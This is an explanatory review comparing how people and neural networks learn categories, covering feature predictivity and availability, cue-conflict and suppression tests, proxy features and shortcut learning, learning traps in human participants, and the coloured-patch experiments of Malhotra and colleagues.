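# Which features people and neural networks use to learn categories, and why their mistakes differ

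## Categories, features and how feature use is tested

In category learning, a person, an animal or a machine learns to treat different things as members of one group. A child who has learned what apples are can recognise an apple she has never seen, expect it to bruise when it falls and name it. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, lists recognition, inference and naming among the common functions of categorization. Psychologists have long studied category learning in people, and computer scientists now train artificial neural networks to do it. These programs adjust many numerical connections until their answers match the labels on a set of examples. People and networks can sort the same pictures equally well using different properties of them. When those properties stop occurring together, they make different mistakes.

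*Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes the typical laboratory procedure. A learner assigns an item to a category, gets feedback with the correct answer and moves on to the next item, until the trials run out or performance reaches a set criterion. Experimenters then use new items to test what the learner took from the training, often without feedback so that the learner doesn't learn from the test. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, for example, people had six blocks of 12 training trials with pairs of shapes. A pair was a "blicket" if its two shapes had the same form or the same colour, and a "dax" if they matched in neither. Some of the later test pairs looked much like trained pairs, but only the rule gave their correct category. Neural networks are trained in broadly the same way. The network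 receives an image, and an algorithm compares its output with the label and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. The network usually goes through the whole training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch.

Experiments since the 1950s have often used categories with a strict rule, such as "all red triangles". The advantage is that the experimenter knows which properties ought to matter. Everyday categories are looser. As Lupyan recounts, most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and no list of conditions covers everything that people call a game.

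### Features, and the difference between having and using them

A feature is any property of an item that a learner could use to decide its category, such as outline, colour, surface texture or the background behind the object. The defining feature is the one that determines membership under the rule the task-setter intends. The definition includes intent because the training examples may fit several rules. Lupyan cautions that an experimenter's list of features may not match the learner's. For example, a child who is starting to read may see an M as an arrangement of strokes, while a practised reader sees it as a single object.

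Two quantities bear on which feature a learner ends up using, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, keep them apart. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right category in the training examples. In their two-category setting the label y is −1 or +1 and the sign of a feature value z points to one category or the other, so the predictivity of the feature is the probability

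ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)),

where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Availability is how easily a given learner can extract the feature from the input. In one set of images Hermann and colleagues raised it by drawing an object larger, so that it covered more pixels. Availability can differ sharply between learners: in the experiments of Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, a patch of a particular colour at a fixed place in the image gave the category away, and people overlooked it although it was in plain view.

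Feature reliance is how much a learner's decisions depend on a feature. When two features are correlated and neither predicts the category perfectly, even the statistically best classifier may make some use of the weaker one, so Hermann and colleagues compare a network's reliance with that of an optimal classifier rather than with zero.

A learner's internal states may contain a feature that the learner does not rely on. Researchers test whether a feature is present by decoding, which means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the feature from the activity of a network's units or from a recording of brain activity. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) defines what a network "represents" in this way, as what a single linear layer can extract from its activations. To test whether the learner uses the feature, researchers must change it, either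 in the input or inside the network, and see whether the decision changes.

The two kinds of evidence often disagree. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions inside a network that counts objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' vectors, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though a probe recovered little about the count. For a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features a probe weighted most and those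 the model's output was sensitive to. Children show a similar mismatch between what they remember and what they use. *The Role of Attention in Category Representation* (Gao, Turner and Sloutsky, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which 4- to 5-year-olds remembered all the features about equally well, even when they sorted by only one. Adults remembered the feature they had used much better than the rest. A memory test would therefore be a poor guide to which feature the children had used, though a fair one for adults.

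### The learners

Adults in an experiment have decades of practice in seeing and naming things. Gao and colleagues conclude from many studies that when a simple rule separates the categories, adults tend to search for it and use it. Children have less practice, and the youngest also seem less able to filter out features that matter little. Children's choices give a more direct view of people's preferences before long experience and schooling.

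A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the layer below. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. Most convolutional networks in comparisons with people learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. These comparisons usually use a network called ResNet-50.

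A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and, from the first layer on, lets every patch exchange information with every other. Because it has no built-in restriction to small neighbourhoods, one might expect it to use overall shape more.

Vision-language models learn from both images and text. CLIP, an influential early model, learned to match photographs with their captions. Later systems join an image-processing network to a language model and answer written questions about a picture.

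A large language model, in its basic form, learns only from text, by predicting the next fragment of a word, and it receives categories as written descriptions. It can learn a new category from examples in its prompt without changing its connections. *S1CogBench* (2026) presented cognitive experiments to models as text, and some models gained more accuracy from repeated feedback than people did.

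### Two learners with the same score

Suppose a training set consists of 50 red circles, all in category A, and 50 blue squares, all in category B. The task's designer intends the categories to depend on shape. Shape and colour each predict the category of all 100 items correctly, so each feature has a predictivity of 1. A learner that uses shape and a learner that uses colour will both score 100% on the training set and on any new red circles and blue squares. These new items can reveal that a learner has merely memorised the training set, but they cannot show whether a learner uses shape or colour.

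Now both learners get 20 different items, ten red squares and ten blue circles, and the task-setter scores the answers by shape. The shape-user scores 100% and the colour-user scores 0%. If the task-setter scored by colour instead, the results would be reversed. Every training example supported the colour-user's rule, so its 0% means only that the task-setter scored by a different rule.

Accuracy on familiar data therefore does not reveal which feature a learner uses. Wardle and Baker (2020) draw the same conclusion in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* from comparisons of people, monkeys and networks, which can reach similar accuracy with very different patterns of response. In a test close to the worked example, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, and colour ended up much easier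 to decode than shape. Decoding measures what the networks represented, so this result does not show how they would have classified a blue circle.

### Cue conflict, suppression and single features

The 20 items that separated the two learners form a cue-conflict test, one in which the features of an item point to different categories. Psychologists have long used such items under other names. Gao and colleagues, for instance, use "hybrids" that take their most relevant feature from one category and most of their other features from another. For photographs, the standard set comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2019 used an image-processing technique called style transfer to give an object from one class the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The set has 1,280 images in 16 classes. If n_s is the number of decisions that match the shape and n_t the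 number that match the texture, the shape bias is

n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Shape bias can mislead because its calculation excludes decisions that match neither shape nor texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that follows shape on 8% of the images and texture on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that follows shape on 80% and texture on 20%, although the second is far more sensitive to both. A rise in shape bias may also mean only that the network has become worse at recognizing texture. The test also depends on the two cues being equally strong, but style transfer doesn't control their strength, and in some of the images one cue is too faint for people to recognize.

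Even with perfect images, a cue-conflict test measures which feature a learner follows when features conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a learner may follow one cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, yet depend mostly on another in ordinary pictures. They instead use a suppression test, which degrades one feature and measures the loss of accuracy. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They suppress texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and they remove colour by converting the image to greyscale. They report relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals.

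Suppressing one feature usually changes other things in the image too. When Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations on 800 photographs, a smoothing filter of this type cut their texture measure to about half, but it also cut their shape measure to about 80%. The shuffled tiles have artificial borders that may disturb a learner for reasons unrelated to shape, and a network trained on similar distortions has an advantage. A small drop in performance also does not show that a learner ignored the suppressed feature. A learner that uses both shape and colour may do just as well without colour, because shape still gives the answer.

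Single-feature transfer items help with that ambiguity. They keep one trained feature and set the others to a neutral value, which shows whether that feature is enough by itself to categorize the item. In the two-feature example, a grey circle can be either a suppression item or a single-feature item. When objects have more features, the tests differ because suppression removes only one feature, while a single-feature item removes all but one. Single-feature items don't show which feature a learner would follow if several were present. A learner may also fail on such an item only because it looks so unlike the training items.

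Malhotra and colleagues combined these items in one design. They taught people and networks five categories of figures made of coloured patches, with shape and a second feature both predicting the category, and then tested four kinds of new item: both features together, the two in conflict, shape alone, and the second feature alone. The pattern across the four identifies the feature in use. For the circles and squares, with two categories and therefore 50% for guessing, the patterns would be these:

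| Learner | New items like the training items | Conflict items, scored by shape | Shape alone | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Goes by colour | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighs both equally | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These patterns describe individual learners, and averaging over a group can hide them. If half of a group uses shape and half uses colour, the group scores 50% on the conflict items, the same as a group in which everyone weighs both features. The single-feature items distinguish the two groups, because the divided group averages 75% on each kind and the other group averages 100%.

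### The problem of a fair comparison

All three tests work on one learner at a time. Comparing a person with a network is harder because the two never take quite the same test.

People and neural networks differ first in the knowledge and experience they bring to learning a category. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) contrasts the modest experience of infants with training sets of billions of image-text pairs and, for Meta's language model Llama, about 15 trillion fragments of text. Adults cannot set aside what they already know. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver who scans the road for pedestrians and cannot separate the task from everything else he knows about them. An algorithm has only the skills it gained in training, and it doesn't tire.

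A learner may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the categories. A person may misunderstand the instructions, or a network may receive the task in a format it can't handle. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a learner does on a given task, and competence, what it is capable of.

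Viewing time can determine whether people or models score higher. Burgert and colleagues showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, to limit the feedback processing that a longer look would allow. In a test of mental imagery, *MentisOculi* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 with people under simulated time limits. The model scored higher than people given five seconds but lower than people given ten.

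The response options also affect the answers. In the original cue-conflict experiment, people clicked on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which Burgert and colleagues suspect biased them towards shape. Their own study used a list of names instead. For networks, the problem is that the scoring considers only a few classes. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and whose second is "cat". If the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", the network is credited with answering "cat" even though its first choice was "rabbit". The choice of images can also bias the comparison. Most of the pictures in the study by Burgert and colleagues were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence.

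Firestone proposed that a "species-fair" comparison should put human-like constraints on machines, put machine-like constraints on people, and adapt the task to suit each. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tried to meet these conditions with 24 children aged 5 to 7 and a convolutional network. The children and the network learned new categories from the same kind of paired pictures with the same number of labels, but their training still differed considerably. The children saw six pairs per category for six seconds each and heard the labels in spoken sentences, while the network trained for 200 epochs. For unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, whereas the children heard only "Look at these!"

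Researchers' interpretations can also be biased. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, use a case study to show how a human point of reference can distort the way people interpret a network's results. Experimenters can make the images, exposure and response options more similar for people and networks, and they can measure each learner against its own baseline, as relative accuracy does. Past experience is much harder to equalise. If the category is entirely new, no learner has prior knowledge of it, but learners still bring habits they formed on earlier categories, and those habits may cause a difference in feature use.

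## Proxy features that stand in for the defining feature

Most photographs of cows also show grass. A learner that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will usually be right, and will be wrong only when a cow stands on a beach or a meadow is empty. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes both mistakes in image networks, which can miss a cow in an unexpected place or caption a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a proxy for "cow" because it appears with cows in the training examples but does not define the category. A learner relies on a proxy if its decisions change when the proxy changes and the defining feature stays the same.

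### Association and influence

The most exact treatment of this two-part definition comes from research on privacy. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) wanted to detect whether a program that makes decisions about people uses protected information indirectly. For example, a shop's software might have no access to a customer's medical records but still work out from her purchases that she is pregnant. They define proxy use as occurring when an intermediate result in the program's computation is strongly associated with the protected information and has a causal influence on the program's output. In category learning, the defining feature takes the place of the protected information. The same two conditions apply, even though a teacher wants the learner to use the defining feature, while a privacy auditor wants the program to ignore the protected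 information.

Datta and colleagues use the example of a retailer choosing who sees certain advertisements to explain why both conditions are necessary. If the retailer sends them to customers who have bought two products typical of pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, it uses those purchases as a proxy for pregnancy. If it chooses customers by two products uncorrelated with pregnancy, it does not use a proxy, even though it could have inferred pregnancy from the same purchase records. A more devious retailer sends baby advertisements to customers it has identified as pregnant and also to customers who are not pregnant but never look at advertisements. Pregnancy is then no longer correlated with receiving the advertisements, but the retailer's inference about pregnancy still helps determine who receives them. An auditor who measured only that correlation would miss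 the proxy use.

The formal version starts from a perfect proxy. A variable X is a perfect proxy for Z if each can be calculated from the other with certainty, which means that there are functions f and g such that

Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1.

The condition must hold in both directions so that it picks out only the relevant part of the input. If only the last digit of a postcode is associated with race, the proxy is that digit, not the whole postcode. Similarly, a whole photograph predicts "cow", but the proxy is the grass. X is influential if changing it while holding every other input fixed can change the output.

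Few real proxies are perfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure both conditions by degree. The strength of the association is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for two unrelated variables. Influence is the probability that the output changes when X takes the value it has for another, randomly chosen individual. An auditor sets a threshold for each quantity and looks for intermediate results that reach both.

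To find proxies, an auditor has to read the program. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how a program's outputs depend on its inputs can satisfy four natural requirements at once. One requirement is that a program should still count as using a piece of information if someone replaces that information with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs. Another is that a program cannot be using information that has no connection with its inputs. These requirements conflict because a proxy can cancel out in the program's overall function. Nobody can read a person's decision rule line by line, so experiments on category learning establish a feature's influence from behaviour, using the cue-conflict and suppression tests. Proxy reliance is therefore a claim about behaviour, and it is weaker than a claim of proxy use in Datta and colleagues' sense.

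In everyday language, "proxy" can refer to either condition. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending", which is about what zip codes could reveal, with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race", which is about what a particular model does. He calls the association a feature's capacity to be a proxy, and points out that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could find this capacity in a great many features. Finding a correlated feature in training images is therefore weak evidence that the learner uses it.

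Tschantz also asks why a classifier uses a proxy. Some classifiers use every feature that correlates with the answer, so they would use the proxy even if the target were available. Others use the proxy only because they cannot use the target. A category learner could rely on a proxy for either reason, and an experimenter could find out which by making the defining feature easier to see. If the learner then stops relying on the proxy, it was using the proxy as a substitute for the defining feature.

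### What a change of surroundings does to the error rate

Suppose a learner has to sort photographs of two equally common species of beetle. The shape of the antennae defines the species, but antennae are small and the learner misreads them in 10% of the photographs. Where the training photographs were taken, one species usually sits on oak leaves and the other on birch leaves, so the leaf indicates the right species 95% of the time. In 1,000 such photographs, a learner that goes by the leaf makes 50 mistakes, while one that goes by the antennae makes 100.

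In another region, both species sit on both trees equally often, so the leaf doesn't help tell them apart. The leaf-user's error rate rises from 5% to 50%, while the antennae-user's stays at 10%.

If misread antennae and misleading leaves occur independently, the two features disagree in 14% of the training photographs, and the leaf indicates the correct category in about two thirds of those. Using both features is therefore no more accurate in training than always following the leaf, and a statistically ideal learner would ignore the antennae, even though they are the defining feature. In the new region, the two features disagree in half of the photographs, and the antennae indicate the correct category in nine out of ten of those.

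By the measures of Datta and colleagues, the association between leaf and species falls from about 0.55 to 0 in the new region, so the leaf is no longer a proxy for the species. The leaf-user still decides by the leaf, and the leaf's influence on its answers stays at 0.5. This is because a leaf taken from a random photograph differs from the original half of the time, and the answer changes whenever it does.

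Even a partial change in the surroundings can reverse which learner does better. If a share w of the photographs comes from the new region, the leaf-user's error rate is 0.05 + 0.45w, which exceeds the other learner's 10% once w is greater than one ninth. The leaf-user can therefore be the worse of the two even when nearly 90% of the photographs still come from the original region, where it did better in every test.

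### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and legitimate cues

Neural network researchers more often use the term "shortcut". Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Unlike a proxy, which is a feature, a shortcut is a rule, and it must fail under some conditions to count as one. The leaf rule is a shortcut because it fails in the second region. If oak and birch had separated the beetles everywhere, the leaf would still have been a proxy and the learner would still have relied on it, but the rule would not have been a shortcut.

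Geirhos and colleagues use a simple task, telling stars from moons, to compare shortcuts with other decision rules. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds white pixels fails even on the training images, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules overfit, meaning that they work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind. At least three rules work on both sets of images: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and going by location. As with the red circles and blue squares, more images of the same kind cannot distinguish these three rules. When the stars and moons appeared in new places, a small network did no better than guessing. It had learned location, although the researchers had intended it to learn shape.

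The article's main contribution, in 2020, was to bring together failures that researchers had studied under separate names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. In one case, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. The article also gives examples from animals and people. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having very poor colour vision, were smelling the paint. Students who learn a chapter by rote can do well in a multiple-choice exam on it without understanding the subject.

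A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it exists whether or not any learner uses it. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) defines spurious features as those that correlate strongly with the labels but are not causal. Some proxies are not spurious. For example, a fever is a proxy for the disease that produces it, and the two are linked by cause rather than by coincidence in the data.

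The web article *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a spurious correlation that became a shortcut. The task was to tell computer code from ordinary prose, but in the training samples all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. In a cue-conflict test with Spanish prose and English code, a large language model fine-tuned on these samples classified the text by language.

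Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the person setting the task allows. A lender may have to keep health information and its proxies out of its decisions, but Datta and colleagues note that an exception could be made for income and expenses, since these bear directly on whether the applicant can repay. They leave this judgement to people instead of building a rule for it into their method. A similar exception applies to the beetles. Relying on the leaf makes sense for a naturalist who works only in the first region, but it would be a fault in software meant for the whole country. People use surroundings too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people respond faster to an object in its expected context, but their performance drops much less than that of networks when the context is missing.

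### Four kinds of feature a network might learn

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, distinguishes four kinds of features that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. Definitional features, such as the shape of a shoe, make something a member of its class. Some likely features are also used by people, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater. Other likely features are not, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. Spurious features are colours, fabrics, backgrounds or the like that happen to go with one class in that dataset.

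Every feature on this list except the definitional ones can serve as a proxy. Shoelaces can stand in for shoes, for example, but a slip-on without them is still a shoe. The classification therefore depends separately on how well a feature predicts the category outside the dataset and on whether people use it. How well it predicts the category can vary with the setting. Cows graze, so grass is a likely feature of cows on farmland, but a spurious one for a network that will have to classify cows on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues observe that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships like this one, and that very large datasets contain them too.

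Freiesleben concludes that networks learn a mixture of all four kinds of feature. In a well-known example of the spurious kind, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As evidence that networks also learn better features, Freiesleben cites transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained on one task to another with a little extra training. This works well in practice, and it could not if the network had learned only coincidental patterns in its first dataset.

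Freiesleben uses testing with concept activation vectors to show that people have concepts for some of the features. Researchers collect images that show a concept, such as the colour red, and images that do not, and find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. They then push the activity along that direction and see whether the network's answers change. With this method, researchers found that one network used colours to identify fire engines and that another used gender to identify aprons, which it associated with women. The method comes closer than a probe to testing whether a feature influences the answer, because it changes the network's internal state. However, it can fail to separate correlated features. If basketballs are the only orange things in the sample images, the direction for "basketball" may really be the direction for "orange". The method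 also cannot find features for which people have no concept, because somebody has to supply examples of the concept.

### Bodies and backgrounds

A video's background is a natural proxy for the action it shows. People usually cook in kitchens and play basketball on courts, so the background gives a fair idea of the action even if nobody is visible. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) compared how much people and networks use the background and the body to recognize actions.

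They began with a public collection of short videos of human actions and kept those that showed only one person and that their software could cleanly separate into body and background. This left 109,089 frames from 121 kinds of action. They used three versions of each frame: the original, a body-only version with a black background, and a background-only version in which software had painted over the person. Because a painted-over silhouette could still reveal the pose, they covered everywhere the body appeared during the video, plus a margin. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original frames.

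Twenty-eight adults took part online. They watched 50 videos, one for each of the 50 actions that the network classified best, and chose among five possible answers for each. Aglinskas and Anzellotti tested the network on the same actions with the same five options, so chance accuracy was 20% for both. The table also includes two other kinds of network. Those labeled "with motion" also received information about how the image moved from frame to frame, and those labeled "two streams" processed the body and background separately.

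| Learner | Original video | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.3% |
| Standard network | 52.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Standard network with motion | 57.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Two streams | 66.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Two streams with motion | 75.0% | 73.8% | 38.8% |

People and the standard network differed much less in how well they could use the background as a proxy than in whether they could manage without it. When the videos showed only the body, the network scored exactly at chance, while people's accuracy hardly fell. When the videos showed only the background, people still chose the right action about three times in four. Counting only accuracy above chance, people kept roughly 72% of their original score on these videos and the network kept about 62%.

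One possible reason for the network's failure is that the videos gave it too little information about bodies. The two-stream network makes this unlikely. It consists of two ResNet-50s, one for the body and one for the background, whose outputs are added together. The quantity that training reduces is the sum of three errors:

L = L_body + L_background + L_combined.

Once an ordinary network can classify the training videos by their backgrounds, its training error no longer pushes it to learn about bodies. Here the body stream has its own error, which stays high until that stream can recognise actions by itself. This network reached 62.5% on bodies alone and, like the people tested, did better with bodies than with backgrounds. Its larger size does not explain the gain, because the standard network with motion also contains two ResNet-50s and scored lower on the original videos. Aglinskas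 and Anzellotti suggest that ordinary training leaves the body information in the videos unused because a body covers only a small part of the frame, so the network learns the background faster.

The experiment's design may exaggerate the contrast. The standard network had never seen a figure on a black background, so it may have failed partly because the images were unfamiliar. The two-stream network had trained on such images. People always saw the background-only videos first, then the bodies, then the originals. Each set came from the same 50 videos, so repetition may have helped them by the time they saw the bodies. They were also much better at the task to begin with, scoring 98% on the original videos while the network scored about half. Even so, practice alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 20% and 94%. The two-stream network scored better on bodies, but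 it differed from the standard one in its design, its training images and the errors it was trained to reduce, so it is unclear which change helped.

### How people get stuck on a proxy

People can also settle on a feature that only partly predicts the category, especially when their own choices determine what they find out. Psychologists call this a learning trap. For example, an investor who loses money on one green-energy company may avoid all such companies from then on. Because she no longer invests in them, she never learns that others were profitable and continues to believe they are all bad investments.

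Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, produced such traps in the laboratory. Their 174 adult participants played beekeepers deciding whether to harvest honey from a hive. They gained one point for harvesting from friendly bees and lost three for harvesting from dangerous ones. The bees differed in body pattern (stripes or spots), wings (single or double) and number of legs (two or six). Two of these features together determined which bees were dangerous, and the third was irrelevant. Participants who avoided a hive did not find out whether its bees were dangerous. They made four blocks of 16 decisions, and each of the eight possible bees appeared twice per block.

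Suppose that the dangerous bees are those with both stripes and double wings. A participant who has been stung a few times may decide to avoid every bee with double wings. This rule classifies 75% of bees correctly and is wrong only about spotted bees with double wings, which are friendly. To the participant it seems perfect, because every bee she approaches gives her a point. She gets 8 points in a block of 16 bees. The full rule would give her 12, and approaching every bee would give her none, since the stings would cancel the gains. This is a milder case than grass and cows because wings are part of the true rule, but the participant still relies on a feature that is associated with danger and doesn't define it alone.

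By the fourth block, 32.2% of the participants were using a one-feature rule of this kind, and 34.5% had found the full rule, which uses the defining combination of features. The remaining third fitted neither rule. Hayes and colleagues counted a participant as following a rule only if at least 15 of the 16 choices in the block agreed with it.

The trap is also hard to escape. Hayes and colleagues describe earlier attempts to prevent it by giving each item unique details, making the outcomes partly random or hiding some of the features. These changes either left the traps as frequent as before or made it harder to learn anything. In their own experiment, participants next watched another player's choices without seeing what that player won or lost. Among trapped participants, 93.3% of those who saw someone follow the same one-feature rule were still using it at the end, while nearly 40% of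 those who saw someone follow the full rule adopted it. The trapped participants who saw the full rule also approached more hives afterwards, about 64% against 50%. People were not merely copying, because participants who already knew the full rule kept it even after watching a player with the simpler one. In a second experiment, watching a player with a different but still inadequate rule also helped some people escape. Trapped participants seem to have needed a reason to try the bees they had been avoiding.

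The action-recognition network learned its proxy even though it received the correct label for every training frame, including those on which the background misled it. The beekeepers learned theirs while seeing outcomes only for the hives they chose. Hayes and colleagues report that people are less likely to fall into such traps when they also find out what the avoided options would have brought. They also describe an experiment by Liquin and Gopnik in which children of 4 and 5 explored more at the start than adults did and fell into the trap less often. Adults' tendency to find a simple rule and act on it can therefore be a disadvantage when the rule also determines what they get to see.

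### Predictive features that people do not use

In all these cases the proxy is something a person can notice, and it eventually leads the learner to a mistake. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, are a harder test of the concept of a proxy. In the best-known example, a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. In another, a small printed patch makes a network classify whatever lies next to it as a toaster. Freiesleben says such attacks could not work if networks had learned all the concepts people use and no others. A natural conclusion is that the networks have learned something faulty.

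Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this conclusion is premature. In their view, attacks largely manipulate real regularities in photographs that people do not use, but that help to predict the category in new images as well as in the training set. In their main experiment, they altered training photographs very slightly so that a trained network would assign each one to a different category. For example, the network might classify a photograph as a cat when people still saw a dog. They then gave each picture its new label and trained a second network on these pictures alone. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the second network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The visible dogs could not have taught it what a cat looks like, so it must have learned from the alterations.

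These features meet both conditions for a proxy. They are associated with the category, and changing them changes the network's answer while the animal in the picture stays the same. Freiesleben places them among the likely features that people do not use. They are not spurious in his sense, because they hold beyond one dataset. They are also poor examples of shortcuts, because a network that uses them does well on new photographs and in many natural settings, and fails only when someone deliberately tampers with them. They count as proxies only because the task-setter wanted the network to recognise dogs by what people see in dogs.

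The experiment shows that some alterations carry useful information about categories, but not whether all of them do. An attack might instead exploit a quirk of one network from which another would learn nothing. The alterations also came from a trained network, so the second network may have picked up part of what the first had learned rather than finding those regularities in nature by itself.

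Freiesleben accepts that the features are predictive, but he objects to the weight that networks give them. Even if a panda's fur has a texture like a gibbon's, the animal's shape should outweigh it, because pandas and gibbons have very different shapes. He also objects that networks miss the causal role of features. In one attack on a model for bank loans, buying a bird was enough to make an applicant eligible. People with more pets may repay their loans more often, but acquiring a pet does not make anyone more creditworthy. Both objections concern how a learner combines its features, and they apply even if each feature is a good predictor.

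Later work has mostly asked what these features are. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed whether people could come to understand them and what they might reveal about natural kinds, the categories that exist independently of human purposes. Florian Boge argued in 2023 that networks acquire only "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These are internal states that function like a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its connections to other concepts. He nevertheless thinks that some of them could correspond to scientific concepts that people have not yet formed, which would make them useful. Geirhos and colleagues also allow that features people overlook may be useful in medicine, where the aim may be to do better than human judgement. If a texture too fine for a radiologist to see reliably indicates a tumour, a hospital has good reason to want a network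 that uses it, provided that the texture also indicates tumours in other hospitals' scans.

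## What people and networks learn from the same new categories

Experimenters can invent new categories, show people and networks the same labeled pictures, and see which features each learns to use. Although the categories are new to both, what they learned from earlier categories still influences them.

Malhotra and colleagues tested those habits most directly, by changing how well the features of their coloured-patch figures predicted the category.

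### Figures made of coloured patches

Each of their images showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, four short and one long, that together looked like a solid figure. "Shape" meant the arrangement of the segments, which was different for each of the five categories. The number, size and colour of the patches varied from image to image, as did the figure's position and orientation. A learner therefore could not succeed by memorising pictures or by using an accidental detail, such as the corner where two segments met.

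A second feature also identified the category, and it differed between experiments. In one experiment, every image in a category had a patch of the same colour in the same place, and no image from another category had a patch there. In the others, it was the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

Each experiment had two versions. In the equal version, every training image had both a coherent shape and the second feature. In the unequal version, every image still had the second feature, but only 80% had a coherent shape. In the other 20%, the segments were scattered across the canvas. A learner that used only shape and guessed on the scattered images would be right on 84% of the training trials, while one that used the second feature could be right on all of them.

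Twenty-five adults took part online in each version. They saw each image for one second, chose one of the five categories and then found out whether they were right. After every 60 training trials, they did 40 test trials without feedback, ten for each of the four kinds of item: "Both", "Conflict", "Shape" (shape alone) and "Non-shape" (the second feature alone, on scattered segments). The correct answer was the category that matched the shape on the first three kinds and the second feature on the last. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

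The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Malhotra and colleagues trained it further on 2,000 of the new images until it classified more than 99% of them correctly, and averaged the results of ten runs.

### What a learner without preferences would do

To have a standard for both, Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner should conclude from the training trials if it had no prior preference for any feature. Their ideal inference model counts how often each value of each feature occurs in each category. For a new image x, the probability of category c is

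P(c | x) ∝ P(c) × ∏ P(x_f | c),

where the product runs over the features f. The probability that a feature has the value k in category c is

P(x_f = k | c) = (N_k + 1) / Σ(N_v + 1),

where N_k is the number of training images in the category that had that value, and the sum runs over all the values v that the feature can take. Adding 1 to every count prevents the model from treating a value it has not yet seen as impossible.

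In the experiment where the whole figure had one colour, the model would have seen about 60 images from each category after 300 training trials. All the images in a category had the same shape and colour. The model would give the category's own shape a probability of 61/65 and each of the other four shapes 1/65, and likewise for colour. If a Conflict item has the shape of category A and the colour of category B, A and B each have a relative weight of 61, and the other three categories each have a weight of 1. The probability of A is then 61/125, or about 0.49.

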